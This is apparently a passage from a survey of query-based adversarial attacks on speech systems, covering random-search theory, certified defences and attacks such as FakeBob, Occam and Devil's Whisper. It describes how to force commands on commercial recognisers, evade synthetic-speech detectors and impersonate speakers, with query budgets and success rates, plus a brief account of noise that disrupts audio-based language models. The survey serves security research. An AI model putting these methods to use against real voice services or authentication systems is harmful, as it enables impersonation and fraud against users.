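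Optimisation theory offers guarantees on how long a random search can take. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, analysed a method that draws a random Gaussian direction u, measures the slope along it from two function values, and moves accordingly:

new x = x − h × [(f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ] × u,

where μ is a small trial distance and h sets the step size. This makes it closer to gradient estimation than to SimBA.

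Suppose f is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so that it has no local minimum that is worse than the global one. Suppose also that L limits its curvature, as in the step-size condition for SimBA, and that the search starts at a distance R from the minimum. To bring the expected value of f within a of the minimum, the method needs a number of steps of the order of

d × LR² / a,

where d is the number of input values. Gradient descent needs about LR²/a. The random method is therefore slower by a factor of at most about d, which is also the headline result of the journal version that Nesterov wrote with Spokoiny, *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*.

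Nesterov checked the result on a quadratic function. At the tightest accuracy for the basic method, gradient descent took 7,654 steps and the random method took about 31,055 blocks of d steps each, or about 4d random steps for every gradient step. Nesterov attributed the factor of 4 to a cautious step size. At that ratio, a recording with 80,000 samples would need about 320,000 random steps in place of one gradient step.

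The bound is a poor forecast of how many queries an attack will need. SimBA succeeded on larger inputs with a tiny fraction of the number it gives. An attacker can stop as soon as the answer changes, without reaching the minimum of the score. The bound also covers the hardest function that meets the assumptions, and most functions are easier.

The assumptions are a larger problem, because a neural network's score is not a convex function of its input. Along some path, the "cat" score might fall from 0.87 to 0.60, climb to 0.80, and only then drop to 0.30. A search that takes small steps and accepts only improvements would stop at 0.60. For smooth functions that are not convex, Nesterov proved that the method needs on the order of d/a² steps to reach an expected gradient size of a. But as with the result of Bergou and colleagues, the model may still correctly label the point the method reaches.

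Even the gap between two scores can violate the smoothness assumption, because it has a kink wherever the highest-scoring competing label changes, for instance from "dog" to "fox". For convex functions with kinks, the guaranteed bound for this method grows with d² instead of d.

### Whether a nearby adversarial example must exist

A search can succeed only if some input near the original produces a wrong answer. The two 2018 papers prove that such an input usually exists, under assumptions about the data. Both proofs use the fact that in high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to the boundary of any region that fills half the space.

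Shafahi and colleagues scale every input value to between 0 and 1, so that the inputs fill a cube. They assume that the examples of a class have a bounded density, with a maximum of U, where U = 1 means that they spread evenly over the whole cube. The classifier may assign at most half of the cube to the class. A random example of the class then has at least the following chance of being misclassified already or having an adversarial example within an L2 distance r:

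1 − U × exp(−2πr²) / (2πr).

For an even spread and r = 1, the chance is 99.97%, but real data is far more concentrated. If the examples of a class are spread evenly over only half the range of each value, U is 2^d. For large d, the formula then stays below zero, and so guarantees nothing, until r reaches about 0.33√d. A perturbation of that length typically changes every value by a third of its full range.

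Speech does worse on this test. If quiet speech uses a tenth of the range of each sample, the necessary change rises to about 0.6 of the full range, six times the range the speech occupies. Neighbouring samples also resemble each other, which concentrates recordings further. The theorem's form fits speech recognition, with one transcript as a class and all other texts as the rest of the cube, but it guarantees nothing for perturbations small enough for a listener to overlook.

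The same applies to Atari observations, which consist of four nearly identical screens with a mostly fixed background. The result is also weak for L∞ limits. With the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, the formula gives a negative value even when the data are spread evenly, but Shafahi and colleagues give a tighter version that helps when a class occupies a very small part of the cube.

Shafahi and colleagues attribute the near-inevitability of adversarial examples mainly to how widely the data spreads, whereas Guo and colleagues associated it with high-dimensional inputs. Shafahi and colleagues proved that enlarging handwritten digits by repeating each pixel leaves the fundamental limit unchanged relative to the size of the image. They also found that classifiers for the more varied CIFAR-10 pictures (3,072 values) were much easier to fool than classifiers for enlarged digits (3,136 values).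 By the same reasoning, storing a recording at a higher sampling rate adds values without making adversarial examples any more inevitable.

Fawzi and colleagues instead assume that a smooth generator turns a list of random Gaussian numbers into the data, so that moving the list by one unit changes the output by at most L. If no class makes up more than half of the data, more than 80% of examples have a differently classified neighbour within a distance of 2L. Whether 2L is small depends on the generator. If outputs are rescaled so that their average size matches that of the random list, and L is then 1, 2L is about 20% of the size of a typical input with 100 random numbers and about 2% with 10,000.

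A smooth generator of speech is plausible, but Fawzi and colleagues tested their bounds only on images. In a game such as Pong, a few positions and speeds determine the whole screen, and moving the ball changes few pixels. The theorem might therefore guarantee a neighbour at a small distance, but that neighbour could be a screen with the ball in another place, where a different action is correct.

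The measurements also show that the theorem explains little of the observed fragility. On CIFAR-10, the bound implied that a change of 10% of a picture's typical size could cause a quarter of the pictures to be misclassified. A change of 0.02% was enough for an ordinary network, and 0.2% was enough for an adversarially trained one. Most of the weakness therefore seems to come from the networks rather than from a limit that applies to every classifier.

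Other proofs make assumptions about the model instead. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) cites proofs for trained two-layer networks, which are much simpler than a modern recogniser. The white-box experiments of Carlini and Wagner on speech and of Huang and colleagues on policies are better evidence that adversarial examples exist in those domains than any of these theorems.

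### Continuous scores that cannot be attacked within the limit

The suggestion is false if it means that a continuous score is enough for a successful attack. Suppose a classifier with two labels and a linear boundary computes its probability from a logit equal to the input's distance from the boundary. At a distance of 2, the probability of the correct label is 0.88. A perturbation of length 1 can lower this only to 0.73, and no perturbation shorter than 2 can change the label. An attacker limited to perturbations of length 1 will therefore fail, even with exact scores and unlimited queries.

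Randomised smoothing extends this counterexample to large neural networks. The operator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, and returns the label that the network gives most often. The share p of copies with that label serves as the score. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that with two labels no perturbation shorter than

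σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The least favourable network has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. Moving the input by a length r then moves the cloud of noisy copies r/σ standard deviations towards the boundary, and the label holds as long as more than half of the cloud stays on the original side.

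With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.87, the guaranteed radius is about 0.56. At worst, a perturbation of length 0.3 can lower the score to 0.70, and one of length 0.5 can lower it to 0.55. The score varies continuously, so SimBA could steadily lower it with perturbations of length up to 0.5 without changing the label.

The operator must estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability and the returned score varies slightly between queries. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies the time this takes as the method's main weakness. The guarantees are also modest. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of photographs against perturbations shorter than 0.5, but for only 12% against perturbations shorter than 3.0. SimBA's perturbations in 2019 averaged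 3.98 in length.

The proof assumes nothing about the underlying network, so it would cover a recogniser that sorts clips into a fixed set of commands. Free transcription is harder to certify this way because noisy copies of a long recording may produce many different texts, with no single text accounting for a large share of the copies.

For policies, the useful guarantee is a lower bound on the expected total reward. The argument for single inputs does not transfer directly because, as *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, an attacker can adapt each perturbation to what has already happened in the episode. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still derives such a bound for policies that receive noisy observations. If such a policy wins 90% of its games, and the attacker's perturbations over a whole game have a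 combined L2 length of at most half the standard deviation of the noise, the win rate cannot fall below about 78%. *CROP* (2021) also provides lower bounds on the total reward under perturbed observations. An attacker may still change individual actions of these policies, but cannot push the expected total reward below the bound. A continuous score therefore makes a search possible, but the search can succeed only if a successful perturbation exists within the permitted distance.

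## Attacks on speech models that reveal their scores

Score-guided attacks on speech existed before Guo and colleagues named speech as an untested use in 2019, although SimBA itself had not been tested on it. In 2018, two groups used genetic search to attack speech models. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava attacked a classifier of single spoken words in *Did you hear that?*, and Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*.

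### How a recogniser scores a text

For a CTC recogniser such as DeepSpeech, the transcription score of a text is the sum over all the paths that reduce to it:

P(text | audio) = sum over paths π of [y₁(π₁) × y₂(π₂) × … × y_F(π_F)].

Here F is the number of frames, and y₁(π₁) is the probability of path π's symbol at frame 1. DeepSpeech produces 50 frames per second, so a ten-letter text without doubled letters has about 10²⁵ paths in three seconds of audio. The recogniser can compute the sum frame by frame from partial sums, without listing every path.

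A token-by-token decoder such as Whisper's can produce a given sequence of N tokens in only one way, so the sequence's score is a single product, P(w₁ | audio) × … × P(w_N | w₁, …, w_{N−1}, audio).

The frame probabilities of a CTC model don't depend on any text, so an attacker who receives the whole table can compute the score of any phrase from one query. In a token-by-token decoder, the probability of each token depends on the tokens before it, so the attacker must be able to feed the chosen phrase to the decoder to score it. The probabilities of the text that the recogniser picked for itself are not enough to compute that score.

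If a recogniser assigns a probability of 0.98 to each of the 50 tokens in a sentence, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.98⁵⁰, or only about 0.36. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, 50 × ln 0.98 = −1.01. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives −0.02 per token, which can be compared between long and short sentences.

Logarithms also keep very small scores usable. If a path's symbol has a probability of 0.03 at each of 250 frames (five seconds), the path's probability is about 10⁻³⁸¹. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, but it can store the natural logarithm, −877. The CTC loss, which developers minimise in training, is the negative logarithm of the correct text's score. An attacker who lowers the CTC loss of a chosen phrase therefore raises that phrase's transcription score.

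### Scores that move without the right words changing

A lower score for the correct text may mean only that a version with an extra comma has become more likely. An attacker who wants a real transcription error has to add up the scores of all the harmless variants, or check the words after removing punctuation. This problem affects Whisper, which writes punctuation, more than DeepSpeech, whose output alphabet is essentially letters and spaces.

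Forcing a chosen sentence is harder than changing one label, because every part of the sentence has to be transcribed correctly. Suppose a target has ten letters and, for simplicity, one frame per letter. Nine of the letters are already the most likely in their frames, each with a probability of 0.6, while the tenth has 0.2 and a rival letter has 0.7. If the attacker raises the nine leading letters to 0.9, the target's score rises 38-fold, but the transcript is still wrong because the rival letter still beats the tenth. An attacker targeting the label "dog" in an image classifier only has to raise that label's score.

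There are also far more alternatives to outscore, since 1,000 words already form 999,000 ordered pairs of different words. Attacks on single commands avoid both difficulties.

### Single spoken commands

Alzantot and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network that classifies one-second audio clips as words such as "yes", "left" and "stop". It is about 90% accurate and returns a probability for each label. To the attacker, it works like an image classifier that takes a sound file as input.

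Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic search that scored each candidate by the target word's probability. The search added noise only to the lowest 8 of the 16 bits in a random subset of the samples, which moves a sample by at most 255 out of 32,768, or less than 1% of the full range. They took 500 clips, 50 for each of ten words, and tried to turn each clip into each of the nine other words. Within 500 generations, 87% of the 4,500 attempts succeeded, and the median attempt took 37 seconds. Untargeted attacks always succeeded.

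They also asked 23 people to label 1,500 of the successful clips. The listeners heard the original word in 89% of cases, the target word in 0.6%, and something else in 9.4%. There is no matching figure for the unaltered clips, so some of those errors may come from recordings that were unclear before the attack.

Alzantot and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm partly because they believed nobody could efficiently compute a gradient through the audio preprocessing. Carlini and Wagner computed one for DeepSpeech in the same month. The genetic search was still useful to an attacker without the model's weights, but it is hard to judge how many queries it needs, since the paper gives a limit on generations and leaves the population size to the published code.

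In the later paper *Adjust-free adversarial example generation in speech recognition using evolutionary multi-objective optimization*, Ishida and Ono (2020) attacked a ten-word classifier trained on the same collection of commands, using 100 candidates for up to 2,000 generations. They wanted a perturbation that would work without exact timing, so they tested every candidate at nine delays of up to half a second. A full run therefore takes 1.8 million model evaluations.

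### Two-word phrases on DeepSpeech

Taori and colleagues applied the genetic approach to free transcription. They used the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, as Carlini and Wagner had, and gave each clip a target of two different words drawn at random from the 1,000 most common in English. They set DeepSpeech to greedy decoding, which is easier to fool than its usual beam search with 500 candidates.

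The paper is inconsistent about what the attacker sees. It argues that a real attacker would have access only to an interface that returns text, and describes treating DeepSpeech as a black box "without using any information on how the transcription is done". But it later explains that the attack reads the model's output logits, the raw values behind the probabilities, and that both stages score candidates by the CTC loss of the target phrase.

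That loss requires a value for every symbol at every frame, which a transcript does not contain. The attack is therefore score-based, and it needs more than a single confidence value for the whole text. Papers used the term *black-box* loosely at the time. *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (2018) uses "grey-box" for an attack that needs the loss function and the final-layer logits, whereas Liu, Kapadia and Williamson (2023), in *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio*, list the attack by Taori and colleagues as black-box. Its success rate does not show how well it would work against services that return only text.

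The first stage is a genetic search that samples parents using a softmax over the candidates' scores. Because these scores are log-probabilities, a candidate that makes the target twice as likely is twice as likely to be picked. If the attack used raw probabilities instead, it would pick parents almost evenly, because those probabilities are all tiny.

Random noise then mutates some of the samples. Taori and colleagues filtered the noise to keep only frequencies above 7 kHz, where human hearing is less sensitive. They also let the mutation probability p change from one generation to the next:

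new p = α × old p + β / |current best score − previous best score|,

where α and β are constants. When the score stalls, the denominator shrinks and mutations become more frequent. This helps with changes that are useless alone but useful together, because several of them can now accumulate before selection removes them.

The second stage starts when the transcript is within two character edits of the target. Random noise over the whole clip is now wasteful because only a few places in the audio still need to change. The attack instead estimates the slope of the CTC loss one audio sample at a time, testing only 100 randomly chosen samples per generation to save queries. By the rule from the linear example, testing 100 of the 80,000 directions in a five-second clip yields about 3.5% of the drop in loss from a true gradient step of the same length.

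Within 3,000 generations, 35% of the clips produced exactly the target phrase, and 22% did so within the first 1,000. Carlini and Wagner, who had access to the gradients, succeeded every time on the same recogniser.

Taori and colleagues also report that the final transcripts were 89.25% similar to the targets, and suggest that near misses could count as successes because people and machines tolerate typos. That percentage overstates the similarity because it divides the average number of wrong characters, 2.3, by the length of the clip's original transcript, which by their figures was about 21 characters. The targets, two common words with a space between them, are perhaps half that long, so dividing by their length would give a similarity nearer 80%. If the average of 2.3 includes the exact matches, the failed clips were about 3.5 characters away from the target. Many of them probably never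 reached the second stage.

The audio similarity of 94.6% needs similar care. It is a correlation coefficient ρ between the original waveform and the altered one. If the perturbation is unrelated to the speech, the ratio of speech power to perturbation power is

ρ² / (1 − ρ²),

which comes to about 8.5 here, an SNR of roughly 9 dB. The corresponding figure for Carlini and Wagner in the same comparison is over 99.9%, or at least 27 dB. The score-guided perturbations therefore had about 60 times as much power. Keeping the noise at high frequencies makes it less noticeable than 9 dB suggests, but Taori and colleagues didn't test the clips on listeners.

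The number of queries is also uncertain because the paper counts generations, not queries. At 100 queries per generation, the full 3,000 generations would take 300,000 queries, while SimBA's targeted pixel attack on ImageNet photographs took 7,899 on average. *Adversarial Attacks on ASR Systems* (2022), which also covers a particle swarm attack on DeepSpeech from 2020, concludes that evolutionary attacks on speech are strong but need many queries. *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition* (2022) criticizes evolutionary and Bayesian searches for the same reason.

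### Whisper and speech-language models

There seems to be no published test of SimBA on free transcription, although a minor one may have escaped notice. The recent attacks on Whisper don't fill this gap because they rely on other kinds of access. *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) attacks Whisper tiny, the smallest version, and deliberately uses only the final transcripts, not the probabilities. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* prepares its audio on Whisper-small and transfers it to other recognisers. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) uses gradients to train short audio snippets that make Whisper end its transcript too early when placed before a recording.

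The reason may be practical. Whisper's weights are public, so anyone who can read its token probabilities can also compute its gradients, which make attacks far more efficient. Many closed services return only text. Few real targets reveal their scores but keep their weights secret.

The experiment would still be easy to set up. The attacker would feed Whisper the target text, add up the log probabilities of its tokens, and accept each random step that raised the sum. It is unknown how many queries this would take. The results on DeepSpeech are a poor guide because Whisper's decoder uses the words already written to predict the next ones. That could make the attack easier once the first few target words are in place, or harder before then by keeping the transcript to a sensible sentence.

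Speech-language models, which take spoken input and answer in text, have the same gap. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), noise played from a laptop badly degraded such a model's transcription of a phone recording. With the default noise reduction switched on, the recorded version of the noise never worked, while the original file still worked 70% of the time. These results show that noise can disturb such models, but not whether their scores would be enough to find that noise.

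### SimBA on detectors of synthetic speech

Researchers have run SimBA directly on waveforms to attack a synthetic-speech detector, which takes a recording and returns a confidence that the voice is fake. This is much easier than making a speech recognizer output a particular sentence, which requires particular sounds in a particular order. The detector has only two possible answers and chooses between them by comparing its confidence with a threshold. Any change that moves the confidence toward the threshold brings the attacker closer to a wrong answer, whichever part of the recording is altered, and a vast number of altered recordings would work.

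In *Can DeepFake Speech be Reliably Detected?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained four open-source detectors on the standard ASVspoof 2019 dataset. They then attacked the detectors using 100 synthetic clips each from the ASVspoof test set, WaveFake and In-the-Wild. The last two datasets contain voices from speech generators that were absent from the training data.

Their version of SimBA uses different directions from the original. At each step it picks q samples at random, shifts each up or down by a small amount α, and queries the detector. It then applies SimBA's usual rule to keep, reverse or drop all q changes together, aiming to raise the "real" probability. Changing q samples by α makes a step of length α√q, so changing 400 samples by α gives the same step length as changing one sample by 20α. The single large change would be more likely to sound like a click.

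A sample can also appear in several batches, since the attack avoids repeats only within a batch. Steps may therefore overlap, so SimBA's bound of ε√T on the length of the perturbation no longer holds exactly. The published algorithm includes a limit on the largest change to any sample, but no line enforces it.

On the ASVspoof test clips, the attack fooled RawNet2, the least accurate of the four detectors, almost every time and the other three about 60% of the time. On WaveFake and In-the-Wild, it fooled every detector more than 90% of the time. The ASVspoof result is better evidence for SimBA because the detectors had error rates below 5% on that set before the attack. Liu and colleagues note that speech from unfamiliar generators is more likely to get past a detector anyway, and they count every attacked clip that passes as a success, so the WaveFake and In-the-Wild figures may include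 clips that needed no perturbation.

For comparison, gradient attacks on the same detectors succeeded on 60% to 100% of ASVspoof clips, depending on the step size, and on nearly all the other clips. SimBA came fairly close without access to the weights, but it is unclear how many queries it needed. Liu and colleagues plotted success against a range of query limits, and the text gives neither a single budget nor an average number of queries per success.

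It is also unclear how the attacked speech sounds. The paper reports human ratings in which the altered voices closely resemble the originals, but the ratings for SimBA and one of the gradient attacks are identical in all twelve cells, so one set was probably copied by mistake. The only other evidence is automatic quality scores. Liu and colleagues also write that black-box attacks tend to add larger perturbations than gradient attacks.

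### Speaker recognition

A speaker recognition system determines who is talking. It condenses a recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice, compares it with the list stored for each enrolled person, and returns a similarity score for each. In verification, the system accepts the speaker if the score for the claimed person reaches a threshold. In open-set identification, it picks the enrolled person with the highest score, or rejects the voice if that score is too low.

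Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, published a score-guided attack on such systems, FakeBob, half a year after SimBA. For a target speaker t and a threshold θ, it minimises

max(θ, highest score of any other speaker) − score of t.

If the threshold is 1.45, the target's score is 0.9 and the highest score among the other speakers is 1.1, the gap is 1.45 − 0.9 = 0.55. Once the gap closes, the system identifies the recording as the target's voice.

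An attacker usually doesn't know the acceptance threshold θ, so FakeBob estimates it first. It queries the system with a voice that the system rejects, notes the highest score, and sets a provisional threshold a tenth higher. It then perturbs the voice until the score reaches that level. If the system still rejects the voice, FakeBob raises the provisional threshold by the same amount and perturbs the voice further. The score at the first acceptance becomes the estimate. On one system with a true threshold of 1.45, the estimate was 1.47.

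Chen and colleagues found that estimating gradients with NES worked clearly better than using a particle swarm. They used 50 queries per estimate and allowed each sample to change by at most 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1. In open-set identification, FakeBob succeeded in 99% of targeted attacks on two open-source systems, taking an average of 86 steps (4,300 queries) on one and 38 steps (1,900 queries) on the other. The perturbations were far quieter than those of Taori and colleagues, with an SNR of about 31 dB. Against the commercial system Talentedsoft, FakeBob always succeeded, within 2,500 queries on average.

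However, Chen and colleagues set lenient thresholds on the open-source systems, which would accept roughly one in ten impostors without any attack, and they enrolled only five speakers. A stricter threshold would require an attack to raise the score further.

Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, measured how the threshold affects an attack on five newer verification models. They ran an NES attack on raw three-second waveforms, starting from random audio and with no limit on the size of the change, so the result is an impersonation rather than a small perturbation of someone's speech. The attack succeeded against all five models at both thresholds they tried, within a limit of 50,000 queries. It took an average of 6,300 queries at the more lenient threshold and 13,600 at the stricter one.

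A waveform of that length has 48,000 values, and most changes to it have little to do with who is speaking. Hwang and colleagues therefore trained a speech generator whose input is a description of a voice, and used NES to search its much smaller input space. The success rate stayed at 100%, and the average number of queries fell to about 300 and 800. A small search space helps only if moving through it changes what the model measures. With a standard generator, YourTTS, the attack succeeded in only 72.6% of cases at the stricter threshold and took 11,000 queries.

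They also tested a faster attack that doesn't search. The attacker sends 50 chosen recordings and collects their scores. Each score approximates the overlap between the recording's voice description and the victim's, so the scores together form a set of linear equations for the victim's description. The attacker solves these equations using their own model and has the generator speak in the resulting voice. With one attempt per victim, the attack fooled the five models in 62% to 92% of cases at the lenient threshold and 17% to 60% at the strict one.

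Hwang and colleagues argue that attackers can often get such scores in practice, because a service may send them to the user's device even if the screen shows only "accepted" or "rejected". They could not test this on commercial services because the major providers had restricted academic testing by early 2025 and did not give permission.

*Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that falls between score-based and decision-based methods. It starts from a clone of the victim's voice and alters the quietest parts so that the audio passes both the speaker check and a detector of synthetic speech. The search adjusts only three settings, such as how quiet a part must be before the attack may alter it, and runs at most 100 trials in each of three modes, for a maximum of 300 queries.

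The attack uses a score if the system returns one and otherwise only the pass-or-fail decision. In the second case, every failed trial counts as 0 and the search stops at the first success. Every trial before then scores the same, so the optimiser has nothing to guide it and the search amounts to guessing settings at random.

Success rates against combined systems ranged from 30% to 97% on ASVspoof clips, depending on the speaker check and the detector. Kamel and colleagues don't separate the results by type of feedback or report how often the unaltered clones would have passed. The high figures show that cloned speech with a few random alterations can be dangerous, but how much the score helped is unknown.

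## Attacks on speech services that return only text

A speech service that returns only a transcript does not give an attacker the probabilities of other phrases, and most small changes to the audio do not change the transcript. Researchers have still attacked such services successfully, either by computing a score from the transcripts or by preparing the audio on open models and querying the service rarely or never.

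### What the services return

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Devil's Whisper*, attacked services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, all of which returned a confidence level with the transcript. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, listed Google and Microsoft as returning confidence values, and Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek as returning only text. *ALIF* (2024) states that most commercial services return final results without confidence values. These papers show that both kinds of service existed, but they are researchers' accounts rather than the providers' documentation, and providers change their services, so they don't establish what any one service returns in 2026.

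Confidence values for single words, like one for the whole transcript, describe only the text the service recognised. Suppose a service returns "turn the light off" with word confidences of 0.97, 0.98, 0.61 and 0.95. An attacker who wants to cause any mistake can target "light", the word with the lowest confidence, and try to lower its value further. The values are much less useful if the attacker wants the service to return "turn the heat off", because the word competing with "light" could be "lights", "right" or "heat". A list of alternative transcripts would help only once "heat" was likely enough to appear on it.

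Confidence values also describe only the current transcript, so they refer to a new text whenever the transcript changes. For example, if the output changes to "turn the lights off", further steps may raise the confidence for "lights" from 0.55 to 0.80 without bringing the attack any closer to "heat".

A voice assistant can give an attacker even less information than a transcript would. Chen, Yuan and colleagues counted an attack on a device as successful if the device carried out the command, such as switching off a light.

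### Turning a transcript into a number

An attacker can use the difference between each returned transcript and another text as an objective. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of character or word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to raise the transcript's word error rate (WER) against the correct text. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to lower the edit distance between the transcript and the chosen phrase.

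Both numbers change in jumps. In the example below, the speaker says "turn the light off", and A, B, C and D are small perturbations. The attacker sees only the last two columns.

| Audio sent | Probability of "light" | Probability of "lights" | Transcript | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.15 | turn the light off | 0% |
| With A | 0.74 | 0.21 | turn the light off | 0% |
| With B | 0.83 | 0.12 | turn the light off | 0% |
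| With A and C | 0.66 | 0.29 | turn the light off | 0% |
| With A, C and D | 0.46 | 0.49 | turn the lights off | 25% |

With the probabilities, an attacker would keep A, reject B, and then add C and D. With the WER alone, A and B both appear to have no effect. SimBA keeps a change only if the objective improves, so it would discard A and never try C and D on top of it. An attacker could change the rule to accept ties, but the search would then keep B as readily as A, because the WER stays the same until a word changes.

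Counting character edits instead of wrong words gives a targeted attack a slightly finer score. If the target is "turn the heat off" and the service returns "light", "height" or "eat" instead of "heat", each output has one wrong word, but they are four, three and one character edits from the target. Spelling is a rough guide to sound, so Chen, Yuan and colleagues compared words by Soundex, a code that gives many similar-sounding words the same label.

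Larger steps can also move the search off the flat stretches. The GATAS method in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* blends the internal codes from which a speech synthesiser produces each sound, so a single trial can change the pronunciation of a word. GATAS searches for audio that still sounds natural but whose transcript has moved away from the original meaning, and the paper reports a 98% success rate. However, GATAS synthesises a new utterance, so this result is weak evidence about adding small random steps to a recording.

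### NP-Attack and the distance to the first error

A better-behaved number comes from asking how loud a perturbation must be before the transcript changes. NP-Attack, which Biolková and Nguyen introduced in *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition*, fixes the shape of the perturbation as a direction θ and measures

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which the transcript of x + λθ/‖θ‖ differs from the transcript of x.

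A small change in θ usually changes g(θ) only slightly, so g can guide a search although the service returns nothing but text.

Each measurement of g takes several queries. The attacker first raises λ in equal steps until the transcript changes, then repeatedly halves the last interval. Suppose the steps are 0.01 and the transcript changes at λ = 0.034. The attacker needs four queries to find that the change lies between 0.03 and 0.04, and four more to narrow this interval to about 0.0006. At eight queries per direction, 5,000 queries would measure 625 directions.

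NP-Attack economises by training a small neural network to predict g(θ). It works much as RIBA does on images:

1. Measure g for a batch of random directions by querying the recogniser.
2. Train the predictor on these directions and their measured distances.
3. Use the predictor's own gradients to find directions for which it predicts a short distance.
4. Measure the true distances of those directions, add them to the training data, and repeat from step 2.

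The attacker can take any number of gradient steps on the predictor without querying the service. The predictor's task is also simpler than a substitute recogniser's, because it outputs a single distance instead of a text.

Biolková and Nguyen tested NP-Attack on a single model, an open-source transformer from the SpeechBrain toolkit with a WER of 2.46% on clean audiobook speech. They used 100 clips of five to ten words that the model had transcribed correctly. With 5,000 queries per clip, the perturbations averaged an L∞ size of 0.028 on a scale from −1 to 1, the same as for SignOpt, a decision-based attack from image research. A Bayesian optimiser averaged 0.064. The paper's SNR, which compares peaks instead of average power, was 29.4 dB for NP-Attack and 29.3 dB for SignOpt. That gap is smaller than the variation between runs, so the two methods performed about equally well with 5,000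 queries.

NP-Attack's advantage is that it needs fewer queries. The paper plots success rates for several perturbation limits, and NP-Attack's rise fastest. At the loosest limit, 0.1, about 100 queries were enough for a successful attack. That limit is much looser than FakeBob's, which allowed each sample to change by only 0.002. The success criterion was also loose, since any change to the transcript counted, even one wrong word. When Biolková and Nguyen required a higher WER, the success rate fell because the perturbation then had to change words the recogniser was more certain of.

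Low-frequency perturbations make image attacks more efficient, so Biolková and Nguyen considered searching the low-frequency part of the audio for their Bayesian baseline. However, they had to alter many frequency components before the transcript changed at all, and random directions worked better. Searching low frequencies, which sped up SimBA on photographs, may therefore not help on speech.

### Occam starts from the target phrase

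Forcing a chosen phrase is harder, because almost every nearby recording produces some other text. The attack Occam, by Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, avoids the flat region by starting on the far side of it, as decision-based attacks on images do. The first candidate is a synthetic voice speaking the target phrase, which the service already transcribes as the attacker wants. The attacker then tries to make this audio resemble the original recording x without losing the transcript. For a candidate x′, the objective is

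L(x′) = the distance from x′ to x, if the service transcribes x′ as the target phrase, and infinity otherwise.

The distance changes smoothly, and the attacker can compute it without querying the service. The attacker needs the transcript only to check whether the phrase is still there.

After an initial jump towards the original recording, Occam uses random search. At each step, it draws a random change, adds a small pull towards the original, and keeps the result if it is closer to the original and still produces the phrase. It also tracks which samples changed in successful steps and varies those more widely afterwards. Because a recording can have nearly 100,000 samples, Occam divides them into groups and changes one group at a time.

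Zheng, Jiang and colleagues tested Occam with ten short commands, such as "open the door", on services from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek. They allowed 10,000 queries per example on Google and 30,000 on the others. All 50 attacks succeeded, as did every attack by the five other decision-based methods in the comparison. This is expected, since these methods start from audio that already works. Occam left less added sound, with an average SNR of 14.4 dB against 6.2 to 8.5 dB for the others. The same kind of random search without the grouping reached 7.1 dB, so its perturbations had about five times the power of Occam's.

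Occam is relevant to the 2019 suggestion because it shows that random search can work on commercial speech recognisers. It also shows that the model doesn't need to return a continuous score, because the attacker can supply a continuous objective of their own. It does not show that a transcription score would guide SimBA from the original recording to a chosen phrase.

The audio an attack starts from may matter more than the feedback it receives. Taori and colleagues could read DeepSpeech's raw outputs, yet their attack succeeded on only 35% of clips. It also used louder perturbations than Occam and, by Zheng, Jiang and colleagues' count, about 300,000 queries. The two attacks were tested on different recognisers and recordings, but Taori and colleagues also had to build the phrase out of noise, whereas Occam starts with a voice speaking it.

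*PhantomSound* (2023) reports attacks on four speech-to-text services that use far fewer queries than earlier work. It reports about 300 queries (five minutes) for an untargeted attack and about 1,500 (25 minutes) for a targeted one.

### Attacks prepared on other models

Devil's Whisper, from 2020, combines a transfer attack with a modest number of queries. Chen, Yuan and colleagues synthesised recordings of about ten commands, varied their speed and background noise, and sent them to the target service. They kept the recordings that the service transcribed correctly and with high confidence, and trained a small local recogniser on them. They used the confidence values to help select training data, not to guide individual steps of the attack. Collecting this data took about 1,500 queries.

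The attack then follows gradients, alternating between the small recogniser and a larger public one. It periodically sends the current audio to the service, and the more target words the transcript contains, the sooner it checks again. In one run against Amazon's service, the transcript went from "I don't" to "notification" and then to the target, "clear notification".

Both models were necessary. Examples from the public recogniser alone rarely worked on the services. When Chen, Yuan and colleagues used a substitute model alone, trained with about 5,100 queries, 25% of its examples worked on Google's service. With the combined method, nearly all the commands worked on most of the services.

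When Zheng, Jiang and colleagues repeated the attack with other commands, it succeeded less often, on 27 of 50. It worked on 13 of 20 commands at Google and Microsoft, which returned confidence values, and on 14 of 30 at the three services that did not, where the attack had to skip its confidence filter. Confidence values may explain the difference, but the services also differ in other ways, and ten commands per service is a small sample.

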